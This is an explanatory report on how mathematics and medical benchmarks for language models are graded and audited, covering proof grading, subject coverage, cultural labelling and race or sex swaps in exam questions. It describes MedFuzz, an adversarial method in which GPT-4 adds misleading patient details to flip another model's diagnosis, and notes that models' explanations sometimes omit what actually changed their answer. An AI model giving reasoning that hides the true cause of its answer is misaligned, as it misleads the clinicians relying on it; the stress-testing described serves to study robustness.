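GSM8K's problems about pet shops and plane tickets can be set in another country without changing the arithmetic, but the answer is still a single number. Most mathematics benchmarks ask for short answers like this because software can check a number against an answer key instantly but can't easily check a page of argument. The marking method therefore limits which mathematics a benchmark can test, whatever topics its makers wanted to include.

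### Turning a problem into a short answer

The AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Many problems don't naturally have such an answer, so the writers adapt them. In one MATH problem, Dora chooses one of four directions at random at every intersection, and the solver must find the probability that her first four moves take her all the way around a certain square. She can go clockwise or anticlockwise, each with probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, so the answer is 1/128. An AIME version could ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 129.

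Answers in MATH can be fractions or formulas, but each must have one standard form. Hendrycks and colleagues simplified fractions and ordered polynomial terms by decreasing degree so that software could grade answers by exact match.

The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a harder competition that students qualify for partly through the AIME, can't be reduced to a final answer for a benchmark to check. It asks for a proof that, for any positive whole numbers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d when n is odd and large enough. The question already states the conclusion, so all the marks are for the argument. The fifth problem asks which values of k make a certain formula always give a whole number, and the answer is every even k. A benchmark could include this problem by checking only the answer, but that would ignore the proof, which is most of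 the work.

Benchmarks leave out modelling and estimation because these problems often have no single right answer. For example, a student asked how many checkouts a supermarket should open on Saturday morning has to decide how long customers may reasonably wait and how unevenly they arrive. One good solution might recommend six checkouts and another eight. A test writer who wants one official answer must supply those assumptions, which leaves the student only a calculation to do.

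Benchmarks leave out even more of research mathematics. *First Proof* (2026) notes that every answer in FrontierMath, a mostly private set of several hundred expert-level problems, is an integer or a symbolic expression. RealMath, which takes questions from research papers, is weighted towards fields such as probability and statistics, whose theorems are better suited to short-answer questions.

Some benchmarks of unsolved problems select problems in a similar way. HorizonMath, the benchmark in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), has 101 problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a computer to check, such as a formula or an explicit construction. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that most open problems call for a proof of a general statement and can't take this form. The required object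 may also not exist, in which case no answer can be correct. The makers of another such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, estimate that 10–40% of its 50 problems are unsolvable.

### Which subjects remain

*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of MATH test problems in each subject. It lists 564 for precalculus, but the table below uses 546, which brings the total to 5,000.

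| Subject in MATH | Test problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1,187 | 23.7% |
| Intermediate algebra | 903 | 18.1% |
| Prealgebra | 871 | 17.4% |
| Precalculus | 546 | 10.9% |
| Number theory | 540 | 10.8% |
| Geometry | 479 | 9.6% |
| Counting and probability | 474 | 9.5% |

The three algebra subjects make up 59% of the test. A different mix of subjects could change which model ranks first, as with the medical questions about children. The AIME covers much the same areas, but a single exam is so short that each problem accounts for 6.7 percentage points of the score.

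Competition mathematics includes some topics that schools rarely teach and omits others that they do. Number theory is more than a tenth of MATH, although most American pupils study little of it. The Common Core standards, which many American states have used, list modelling and statistics as parts of high-school mathematics, but MATH has no subject for either, or for calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues included calculus, statistics and linear algebra in AMPS, a separate collection of exercises for training models. MATH therefore probably lacks calculus because the competitions avoid it, rather than because the team considered it unimportant.

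*U-MATH* (2024), a set of 1,100 university-level problems, has the opposite emphasis. Differential, integral and multivariable calculus, along with sequences and series, account for 760 problems, or 69%. The rest are algebra and precalculus. It has no category for probability or statistics, or for topology and other subjects that students learn mainly through proofs. A model could do well on both MATH and U-MATH without being tested on these proof-based subjects.

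The MATH benchmark covers only elementary parts of a handful of the 63 main areas in the 2020 Mathematics Subject Classification, which journals use to index papers. The full list includes partial differential equations, mathematical logic and fluid mechanics.

A benchmark that accepts a wider range of answers can still cover few subjects. *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 unsolved conjectures from a website about problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. It accepts full proofs, but by a rough count 35 of the conjectures are in number theory, 22 in combinatorics, 10 in the geometry of points and distances, and only one in any other field. Bloom, who runs the website and chose the problems, acknowledges a heavy bias towards Erdős's favourite topics and his own. Seven problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different,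 so one new idea about them could conceivably solve several problems.

### National exams differ in content and format

China's university entrance exam, the Gaokao, includes some of the mathematics missing from American competitions. *CORE* (2025) describes GaokaoMathQA, a benchmark of Gaokao questions, as covering functions, geometry, probability and calculus in multiple-choice and open-ended form. A model's AIME score doesn't directly measure its ability in calculus, which a Chinese school leaver would consider an ordinary exam topic.

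Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM, differs more in format. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, collected 264 of its mathematics questions from 2017 to 2022. All are multiple-choice, and 62.5% include a diagram, graph, table or photograph. A text-only benchmark would exclude the questions with visuals, and so would leave out much of the exam's testing of how well students read graphs and tables.

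Brant and colleagues tested whether models could judge how hard each exam question was for students, replacing the images with written descriptions. Across the whole exam, the models' estimates were worse for questions with visual material. The descriptions may have left out important details, but questions with images may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

A benchmark can include problems from more countries without covering more kinds of mathematics. *MathNet* (2026) draws on olympiads and team selection tests from countries including Brazil, China, Croatia and Romania. It is less American than MATH, but its problems are still olympiad mathematics, sorted by common olympiad topics.

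### Right answers with bad proofs

A model can reach a correct short answer through false reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2, an early language model, had to find the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b) for positive numbers a and b, where a > b and ab = 8. GPT-2 wrote a string of false inequalities but ended with the correct answer, 8. Software that checks only the final answer would give it full marks.

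In 2025, many stronger models also had trouble with proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 11 models on that year's six USAMO problems. Leading models were then about as good as top students at competitions with numerical answers, but the best USAMO average was 12.6 points out of 42, and seven models scored below 5%. The models often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held, which can produce a correct numerical answer but is not a proof. QwQ correctly worked out that every even k solves the fifth problem, but gave only "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training that rewards a single final answer.

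USAMO problems require proofs, but they are also harder than AIME problems, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of grading the proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in difficulty by using 112 problems from a final-answer benchmark. They collected solutions that reached the right answer and had human judges check the reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer scores, but requiring a valid proof lowered o3's score by almost 30% and Gemini's by only 8%.

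The gap persisted in early 2026 on research-level problems. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark still being updated, pairs proof questions with short follow-ups that software can mark. One question asks for a closed formula, meaning one without a long sum, for the number of graphs of a certain type. The follow-ups ask for the number in three particular cases. One model found a formula that still required a sum. The expert gave it two points out of three, although such a formula can produce the right number in every case.

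GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-ups and completely solved an estimated 49% of the proof questions. The 26-point gap is approximate, because the two figures cover different numbers of questions and the second includes statistical estimates for some ungraded answers. On the 40 questions marked both ways, the correlation between the two scores was 0.51, so final answers account for about a quarter of the variation in proof grades, although disagreement among graders probably lowers that figure.

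### What current models can prove

The weak olympiad results of 2025 are out of date. In July of that year, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs. A model from the Chinese company RedNote earned a perfect score in July 2026, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

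Models have also improved at research proofs. The First Proof project gives them problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, and experts mark the proofs. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers tested four systems on ten problems. The best solved six or seven, according to Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, on ten new problems in October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine. The other three systems solved four, three and none.

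AI has also settled problems that no human had solved, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom compared five models under equal conditions, giving each model one $300 attempt at each of the 68 Erdős conjectures. GPT-6 Astra settled two, while two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable settled none. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled five in all.

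One of the five problems dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The problem is to find how small the largest number can be in such a set with n members. Doubling each time gives 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Erdős conjectured that this could not be improved by more than a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be less than any chosen fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, for suitable large n.

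The models had to write these proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. A benchmark that uses Lean can therefore require proofs and still mark them automatically and reliably. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) observed when OpenAI announced Lean-checked solutions to ten other open problems. Bloom checked this match for the conjectures that the team had translated into Lean by machine.

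Using Lean also excludes some mathematics, because its library must contain the definitions a problem needs, or they must be short enough to add. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while proving standard results that the library lacks. The benchmark does not test the ability to find good questions, either. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the key statements than to prove them.

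### The case for narrow tests

Human graders do not always agree on a proof's mark, whereas software gives the same answer the same mark every time. Judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* agreed on whether a proof was correct in 90.4% of double-marked cases. On *IMProofBench*'s four-point scale, graders gave the same score only 56.2% of the time. Expert marking also takes a lot of work. The second First Proof batch needed thirty referees for 39 submissions, and every new system requires more marking.

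Language models can do some of this marking. GPT-5 matched human verdicts on 89.3% of a sample from *The Open Proof Corpus*, close to the rate at which humans agreed with one another. Smaller models are less reliable. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a flawed proof that graders with a marking scheme gave the maximum seven points in all 16 attempts, while the human mark was two. The smaller models tended to reward proofs that looked like the expected solution, but the study did not find this effect in larger models.

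A fixed test also makes progress easy to follow. The best model in the original MATH paper scored 6.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that reaching 40% by scale alone would take an impractical 10³⁵ parameters. Four years later, Petrov and colleagues described MATH as effectively solved. Results on First Proof can't be compared as cleanly, because both its problems and its marking rules have changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining its second and third batches into a single success rate.

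The creators of these benchmarks do not claim to cover all of mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues presented MATH as a set of competition problems that test how well a solver chooses and combines techniques, which is reasonable to measure on its own. The domain bias arises when someone treats the score as a measure of general mathematical ability. The argument that these benchmarks are useful for comparing models also weakens as scores approach the maximum, as they have on MedQA.

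## What can be found by reading and counting the questions?

An auditor has to go through a benchmark's questions to find out whether its stories are mostly about men, or are written as if the reader lives in the United States. A list of subjects doesn't include this information, although MATH's list of seven is enough to show that it has no calculus. Researchers coded the banks of medical practice questions by hand. In larger audits, researchers have linked the names in questions to a database, asked about 200 people to label questions, or trained software to predict a patient's sex from the rest of the text.

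### Who writes the questions

Kraft and colleagues started with the papers that introduced 30 popular question-answering benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. Two people coded each paper, and their agreement after allowing for chance was 0.78.

Human workers wrote, answered or checked material for 29 of the benchmarks. For 17 of those, the researchers disclosed nothing about who the workers were, and no team reported the workers' age, gender or ethnicity. Four teams, including the one behind MATH, said where their workers came from or were recruited, which was always the United States, Canada or North America in general. The researchers were also concentrated in a few places. Thirteen papers had an author from the Allen Institute for AI and eight had one from the University of Washington, both in Seattle.

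GSM8K's creators named Surge AI as the company that supplied workers, but did not say how it chose them or where they lived. About two thirds of the papers contain the word "diverse" or "diversity", but only to describe things like topics and wording, never people. Because so much was undisclosed, Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the writers' backgrounds explain the skews in their questions.

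### What linking "Lisa" to a database can show

For 20 of the datasets, the team then used Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to look up the people and places in the questions. Some datasets already identify the Wikipedia article behind each question. For the rest, software found names in the text and picked the most likely database entry. For example, given "Where is the city of Bielefeld?", the software finds the entry for the German city, which includes its coordinates. The team collected the gender, occupation, religion and location recorded in each entry.

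Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data. Most geographic coordinates were in North America and Western Europe. All the datasets based on Wikipedia had many more men than women. WinoGrande and HellaSwag, two sets of everyday reasoning questions, were the most balanced by gender.

Kraft and colleagues left out MATH because it would have needed specialist knowledge or a lot of extra labelling. MMLU gave fewer than 100 matches, for things such as types of cell. MedQA and MedMCQA were not among the 30 benchmarks, so GSM8K is the only medical or mathematical benchmark with results.

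| Found in GSM8K | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches in Wikidata | 1,096 |
| Genders | 787 |
| Occupations | 602 |
| Religions | 90 |
| Coordinates | 77 |
| Location names | 1,239 |

The ten most common occupations for men in GSM8K included several sports, while those for women leaned towards entertainment. These occupations probably reflect who is famous enough for Wikidata more than what GSM8K's invented characters do, since the software matched 480 of the names to real people and 99 to fictional ones. If it matches the Lisa who sells chocolate bars with Peter to a famous singer called Lisa, for example, Wikidata supplies the singer's occupation, religion and country. There are also 16 times as many location names as coordinates, and many of those names are probably the home countries of famous namesakes.

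The gender count is more believable, because a character named Lisa is presumably female whichever Lisa the software picks from the database. Counting pronouns is simpler and doesn't require guessing who the characters are. In CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the database method found only 28 men and 5 women, while a search for words such as "he" and "she" found 179 questions with male words and 49 with female words. The same search would work on GSM8K and MedQA.

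### Asking people what the solver needs to know

Software that looks for names will miss a question about American tax law that mentions nobody. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had people read the questions instead. They drew 50 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. At least three annotators read each question and tagged it if answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The guidelines gave examples such as the coloured powder of the Hindu festival Holi, distances in miles, and "boot" for the trunk of a car. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators applied the same tag.

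By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. Among the questions tagged with a single region, 64.5% needed knowledge of North America and 20.4% needed knowledge of Europe, for a total of 84.9%. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags.

| Subject area | Questions labelled | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2.4% |
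| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5.4% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18.0% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 34.7% |
| General knowledge | 100 | 64 | 64.0% |
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68.0% |

The paper's text gives 30 sensitive science questions, but its table gives 23. The question counts for the six areas add up to 792 only if 23 is used.

The 28% applies to a sample in which every subject counts equally, though Singh and colleagues describe it as a share of all MMLU questions. In the full test, the subjects differ greatly in size. Moral Scenarios, where the annotators labelled all 50 sampled questions as sensitive, makes up 1.8% of the sample but about 6% of the full test.

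The share also depends on how the guidelines define culture. They include philosophical concepts, on the grounds that an idea such as Hume's account of practical reason belongs to a Western tradition. The annotators labelled more than 80% of the Philosophy questions as sensitive. A team that treated philosophy as universal would have reported a lower share for the same benchmark.

### Do these questions change which model ranks first?

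Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions in 42 languages, then ranked them separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. Compared with the full ranking, an average of 5.7 models per language changed place on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. The researchers conclude that cultural content distorts the rankings.

Part of this difference would appear even if the labels meant nothing. The other questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them will resemble the full ranking. The two groups also differ in subject, with more than half of the sensitive questions coming from the humanities and 45% of the others from science, technology and mathematics. A model that is relatively good at history will therefore rise in the ranking on the sensitive questions, regardless of its knowledge of American culture.

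The accuracy scores show how much the subjects matter. Models did better on the sensitive questions than on the others, though one would expect the opposite if culture made questions harder. When Singh and colleagues built a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind and a more even mix of subjects, models did worse on the sensitive ones.

The effect of the sensitive questions on the ranking also depended on the language. In English, four models moved by one place on the sensitive questions, the same number as on the others. In Chinese, 12 models moved on the sensitive questions and four on the others. The questions and labels were the same in both languages, so translation, or how well each model handles Chinese, probably explains part of the difference. A stronger test would compare the sensitive questions with equally large random samples from the same subjects.

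### Can annotators see what is local about medicine?

The annotators found no culturally sensitive questions among the 50 from Clinical Knowledge. Those 50 may each have the same answer everywhere, like the question of which molecule powers muscle contraction. But the subject also contains a question about how many times to try inserting a cannula (a thin tube) into a vein before handing over to a senior colleague. The answer is a rule about hospital practice, and hospitals in another country could have a different one.

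The guidelines may have made such local rules harder to notice. Annotators learned not to count universal scientific principles as culture, and a question about when to start mammograms looks like science to anyone who knows only one country's recommendation. A doctor who doesn't know that other countries' recommendations differ could make the same mistake.

The result depends on which question annotators answer. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 1,926 exams from 52 countries for *INCLUDE*, with help from native speakers, and labelled each exam as a whole. They classed clinical guidelines as explicitly regional knowledge, alongside local laws and licensing requirements. This avoids treating all medicine as universal, but one label for a whole exam can't separate a question about the bones of the hand from one about prescribing rules.

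The successor benchmark, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), labels each question separately. GPT-5.5 sorted more than 220,000 questions, about 13,000 of them medical, into four types. One type covers questions whose correct answer could differ between places because local rules differ. It includes questions about prescription rules, but not questions about anatomy or how drugs work. Checking whether the answer depends on local rules suits medicine much better than checking whether a question needs cultural knowledge, but GPT-5.5 can do this only if it has learned that the rules differ.

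Separating the types of question also shows differences that a single "culturally sensitive" label would hide. GPT-5.5 scored 86.1% on well-documented facts about a place but 72.5% on knowledge found mainly in local sources. It scored 76.2% on questions whose answer depends on the country and 78.7% on those whose answer is the same everywhere. The exams differ in subject and difficulty, so these gaps are only a rough guide to what the model lacks.

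### Agreement between annotators

If two people can't agree on a label, a count of that label means little. Some agreement is bound to happen by chance, so researchers subtract it. To check the labels in INCLUDE-2.0, two AI experts independently sorted 100 questions into the four types and agreed on 76. Random labelling with the same frequencies would have produced agreement on about 26. The statistic known as Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

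(76 − 26) / (100 − 26) = 50 / 74 = 0.68

The main text of the paper presents 0.68 as the agreement between people and GPT-5.5, but its appendix shows that this is the agreement between the two people. GPT-5.5 agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.73. It gave the same label as they did on 89.5% of the 76 questions where they agreed.

Singh and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of annotators. A value below zero means people agreed less often than chance would predict. Annotators were unanimous about Anatomy and disagreed most about Moral Scenarios. The final labels for Moral Scenarios don't show this disagreement, because all 50 questions passed the threshold of half the votes. Publishing the share of annotators who chose each label would have shown it.

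High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. If every annotator wrongly believes that screening starts at the same age everywhere, they will all label a question about that age as universal.

### Guessing the patient's sex from the rest of the question

A stereotype can also be spread so thinly across questions that no reader would notice it. One vignette about a woman who drinks wine is unremarkable, but a hundred such vignettes and a hundred about men who drink "alcohol" form a pattern. In *Exploring Language Patterns in a Medical Licensure Exam Item Bank* (2021), Padhee, Swygert and Micir looked for such patterns in more than 20,000 questions from a confidential American licensing bank. Swygert and Micir worked at NBME, and Padhee was an intern there.

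The team first deleted the patient's age and every word that indicated sex, along with numbers, units and common non-medical words. "A 67-year-old woman with congenital bicuspid aortic valve" became "congenital bicuspid aortic valve". They then used software to sort the questions into five clusters with similar content. Within each cluster, they trained models to predict the patient's sex from 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. The best model used only the words in each question, giving more weight to rare ones.

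| Cluster | Always guessing the more common sex | Prediction from the text | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 64% | 12 |
| 2 | 56% | 67% | 11 |
| 3 (pregnancy and gynaecology) | 74% | 84% | 10 |
| 4 | 52% | 63% | 11 |
| 5 | 51% | 68% | 17 |

The clusters had about 800 test questions each on average, so gains of this size are well beyond chance. But a gain is not necessarily a sign of stereotyping. Cluster 3 has many words such as "uterus", "menstrual" and "gestation", which can reveal a patient's sex even after "woman" is deleted. The model was most accurate on this cluster, at 84%, but gained least over simple guessing because 74% of the patients were women.

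The drinking pattern appeared in cluster 5, where the text helped most. "Alcohol" was more prominent in questions about men and "wine" in questions about women. Padhee and colleagues leave it to the exam's physicians to decide whether this is a stereotype. The comparison probably exaggerates the pattern, because it covers only questions where the model guessed the sex correctly. If the model had learned to associate wine with women, it would tend to guess wrong when a man drank wine, and the comparison would leave out that question.

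Single words can also mislead. "Oral" was common in questions about women aged 18 to 34. Oral contraceptives seem a more likely explanation than the team's suggestion that question writers may be paying more attention to mouth disease in these patients.

The baseline makes the results for age look more impressive than they are. In cluster 3, the model picked the correct age group 81% of the time, against a baseline of 25%. That baseline is the average of the groups' shares, which always equals one divided by the number of groups, so 25% means only that the cluster had four age groups. If three quarters of its patients were aged 18 to 34, which is plausible for pregnancy, always guessing that group would be right 75% of the time, and reading the text would improve accuracy by only 6 percentage points.

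Padhee and colleagues also tried two language models trained on scientific or medical text, and neither beat the simple word method. One of them, BioClinicalBERT, guessed the sex correctly in only 30% of cluster 2. Because there were two possible answers, reversing every guess would have scored 70%, better than any other method in that cluster. A fault in the training is therefore a more likely cause than the explanation the team gives for lower accuracy, which is that models sensitive to context pick up fewer repetitive patterns.

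A better baseline would be how often a program guesses the patient's sex correctly from the diagnosis alone, which would help separate medical differences from stereotypes. If that figure were 63% in cluster 5 (an invented number), the rest of the text would add 5 points instead of 17. Some of those 5 points could still be legitimate, since the same disease can cause different symptoms in men and women, but the physicians would have far fewer words to review.

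### How 117 questions about Colombian towns distort a count

Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, audited SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. The questions do not come from an exam, but the audit shows how a correct count can mislead. It found 362 questions (8.4%) about the Global South, which roughly means Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia. Of these, 128 were about Colombia, including 117 that asked when a municipality there was founded. One contributor was responsible for the cluster. Without the Colombian questions, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%.

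A model could answer all 117 questions about Colombia from one list of towns and dates while knowing nothing about Colombian law, food or medicine. Having that list could add 2.7 percentage points to its score on the whole benchmark. A map of the dataset would therefore make Colombia look better covered than it is. Repetition affects medical counts too. The fitness-tracker questions, for example, made older patients seem more numerous than they were. An auditor should therefore count contributors, sources and question templates as well as countries.

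Zahra and colleagues also scored every question for cultural narrowness on a six-part scale, but these scores are less convincing than the count. Two raters scored 52 questions, then discussed their disagreements. Even so, agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.94, on whether a question requires a single answer, to −0.40, on whether the Global South is absent or appears only in colonial terms.

As a check, the team wrote 50 questions about subjects such as oral traditions. These questions averaged 0.64 on the scale, where a higher score means a narrower question, compared with 1.78 for SimpleQA. On one part of the scale, every SimpleQA question got a point for depending mainly on English-language records, and none of the new questions did. That part accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point difference, and the other five parts together account for only 0.14.

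### Choosing a method for the fault

No method finds all four of the faults that can bias a benchmark, and some faults need a method of their own.

| Fault | Linking names to a database | Labels from readers | Predicting sex or age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed representation, including stereotypes | finds missing groups and places if the names are real | finds missing groups, but can overlook patterns spread over many questions | finds stereotyped wording, mixed with real medical differences |
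| Content that needs local knowledge | finds place names, but not unstated assumptions | finds what the readers recognise as local | misses it |
| Prejudiced or outdated answer key | misses it | finds it only if readers check the answers | misses it |
| Lopsided subject coverage | misses most of it | finds it if readers record the subject | misses it |

Searching MedQA for words that give each patient's sex, age and race would be an easy first step, and Padhee and colleagues' method could follow. Checking the answer keys would require doctors from several countries.

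A pattern in the wording may also have no effect on scores, just as ethnic labels barely changed the Imperial College students' average. To find out whether "wine" matters to a model, an evaluator would have to change it to "alcohol", keep everything else the same, and ask the question again.

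## What does changing a patient's race or sex in a question reveal?

A counterfactual swap changes one detail that should not affect the correct answer, such as replacing "wine" with "alcohol". Most swaps in medical questions change the patient's race or sex. The evaluator first removes questions where the trait matters medically, such as those about pregnancy. The model then answers each remaining question with and without the change.

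The evaluator can compare the answers by flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes, or by accuracy gap, which is the difference between its scores on the two versions. If changing White patients to Black in 1,000 questions makes 60 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right, the flip rate is at least 12%, but the accuracy gap is zero.

### Swaps that change only a label

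*Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on 100 MedQA vignettes. Two medical experts had confirmed that the answers did not depend on the patient's sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Adding such labels changed up to 15% of one question-answering system's answers and up to 23% of another's. As a control for the effect of any small edit, the team replaced "patient" with "person" in the first sentence, which changed only 2% of answers. Both systems were weak even for their time, answering about 40% of questions correctly when guessing would give 25%.

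In *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on language models such as GPT-4o. For each of MedQA's 1,273 American test questions, they asked GPT-4 whether changing the patient's sex or ethnicity would affect the outcome. GPT-4's answers ruled out nearly half the questions for each trait. After cleaning the rest by hand and adding questions from the training set, they had 1,041 questions for sex and 1,068 for ethnicity. They swapped every gendered word in the first set and added a line to each question in the second naming one of five ethnic groups.

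No medical professional checked the questions, and the team acknowledges that some unsuitable ones may remain. Filtering with GPT-4 can also hide bias. If GPT-4 wrongly links a disease to race, it will remove the questions most likely to expose that mistake, and two of the five models tested were versions of GPT-4.

Four of the five models showed no significant accuracy gap. GPT-4o, scored on the most common of its five answers to each question, got 89.2% on both the male and the female versions. The exception, Llama 3 8B, got 35.1% of its first answers right with no ethnicity stated, 36.1% for Caucasian patients and 29.2% for African patients. The added line alone can't explain the gap between Caucasian and African patients, because both versions had one. The significance test appears to treat the five answers to each question as independent, which overstates the evidence, but chance would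 still be an unlikely explanation for a 5.9-point drop from the version with no ethnicity over 1,068 questions.

### Adding a story to the label

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, argued that changing one word is often not enough to expose bias. Their dataset, now called FairMedQA, starts from the same 1,273 questions. The team used simple rules and GPT-4o to remove questions that had no patient, needed an image or might depend on race or sex, which left 801. They then took out each patient's demographic details and created six versions of each question, one each for a White, Black, male, female, high-income and low-income patient, for a total of 4,806 variants.

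GPT-4.1 wrote the variants, with instructions to add background details likely to provoke a biased answer. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, answered each one. If it gave the same answer as it had to the neutral version, GPT-4.1 could revise the variant up to twice. Four reviewers, two of them with medical training, checked the final variants and edited fewer than 100 of them.

Of the five models tested, GPT-4.1 had the smallest accuracy gaps, but it still scored 14.9 points lower for Black patients than for White ones, 10.9 points lower for women than for men, and 13.2 points lower for poor patients than for rich ones. Qwen-Max had the largest gaps, between 24.7 and 29.1 points. Changing a patient from White to Black also made GPT-4.1's answers wrong much more often than it made them right. The model was right only about the White patient on 16.2% of questions, which, given the 14.9-point gap,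 implies that it was right only about the Black patient on about 1.3%. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that twelve models had gaps of 3 to 19 points on the later version of the dataset.

On an earlier dataset that changed only the patient's race or sex label, GPT-4o's gap was 4.2 points for race and 1.5 for sex. On FairMedQA, which also adds stories, the gaps were 18.7 and 14.1 points. The two datasets use different cases, but the added stories probably account for much of the increase.

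In one published pair of stories, a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears a week after chemotherapy, and the question asks how the drug works. The drug is cisplatin, which can damage hearing and kills cancer cells by cross-linking their DNA. In the White version, the man lives in an affluent suburb and a dedicated team treats him at a nationally recognised cancer centre. In the Black version, he lives in a poor area, goes to a community clinic, is confused about his treatment, and has insurance that ruled out certain standard drug regimens. GPT-4o got the White version right and the Black version wrong.

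These two patients differ in much more than race. The remark about insurance is also a clinical clue. Cisplatin is a standard treatment, so a patient who could not get the standard treatment may well have received a different drug. FairMedQA's gaps show that stories about disadvantage can mislead models, but they don't show how the word "Black" alone would affect the models' answers.

*MedFuzz* starts from the idea that stories like these do appear in real medical notes. Clinics have no equivalent of NBME's rules against stereotypes for exam writers. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a language model may include the patient's income, country of origin and faith in herbal remedies, whether or not they matter. A high score on exam questions without such details may not carry over to the clinic.

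MedFuzz gave GPT-4 the correct answer to each question and had it add misleading patient details that should not change that answer. GPT-4 could make up to five attempts per question, using the tested model's reasoning and confidence on each failed attempt to plan the next. In one case, GPT-3.5 first correctly diagnosed a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease, but switched to another blood disorder, haemoglobin C, after GPT-4 added several details, including that his family was poor, used herbal remedies and came from a region where haemoglobin C is common.

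Any added text can change a model's answer, so the team also tested controls. For each of several successful attacks, GPT-4 wrote 30 rewrites with the same sentence structure but harmless details, such as parents who are researchers and trust modern medicine. In the sickle cell case, none of the 30 controls affected GPT-3.5 as much as the attack did. In the other cases, between 10% and 63% of the controls had at least as large an effect as the attack. An apparent example of bias may therefore only reflect a model's sensitivity to wording.

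The models' explanations did not reliably reveal the cause either. In 10–20% of the successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the explanation mentioned none of the added details.

### A study in which one answer in five changed

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, again used plain labels. They put a short description before each of 150 randomly chosen MedQA questions, making the patient male or female and White, Black or Hispanic. Six models answered the original questions and all six labelled versions. Their answers differed from the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (6 models × 150 questions × 6 labels), or 20.3%.

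The labels often did not fit the questions. The program kept the patient's age if the question opened with a description it could recognise, and otherwise used 45. It therefore added a description of a 45-year-old to the start of a newborn's case, and one of a 45-year-old white man to the start of a sentence about a 25-year-old woman with double vision. MedGemma 27B changed its answer to the double-vision question under four of the six labels, and an automated judge flagged two of the changes as stereotyping. But it is hard to tell from the text which of the two people is the patient.

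In another case, the label "45-year-old Black male" precedes a statistics question that doesn't involve a patient. MedGemma gave the same answer every time, which the team presents as an example of robustness.

The team also describes no step to remove questions where sex or race matters, and no clinician checked whether the changed answers were wrong. The reported rates for individual models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. Because every model faced the same number of comparisons, the average should be 20.3%, so the two sets of figures can't be measuring the same thing.

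The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0.7 some answers would have changed even without a label. The team ran each original question ten times, enough to measure this variation, but did not report the result.

### How often answers change without a swap

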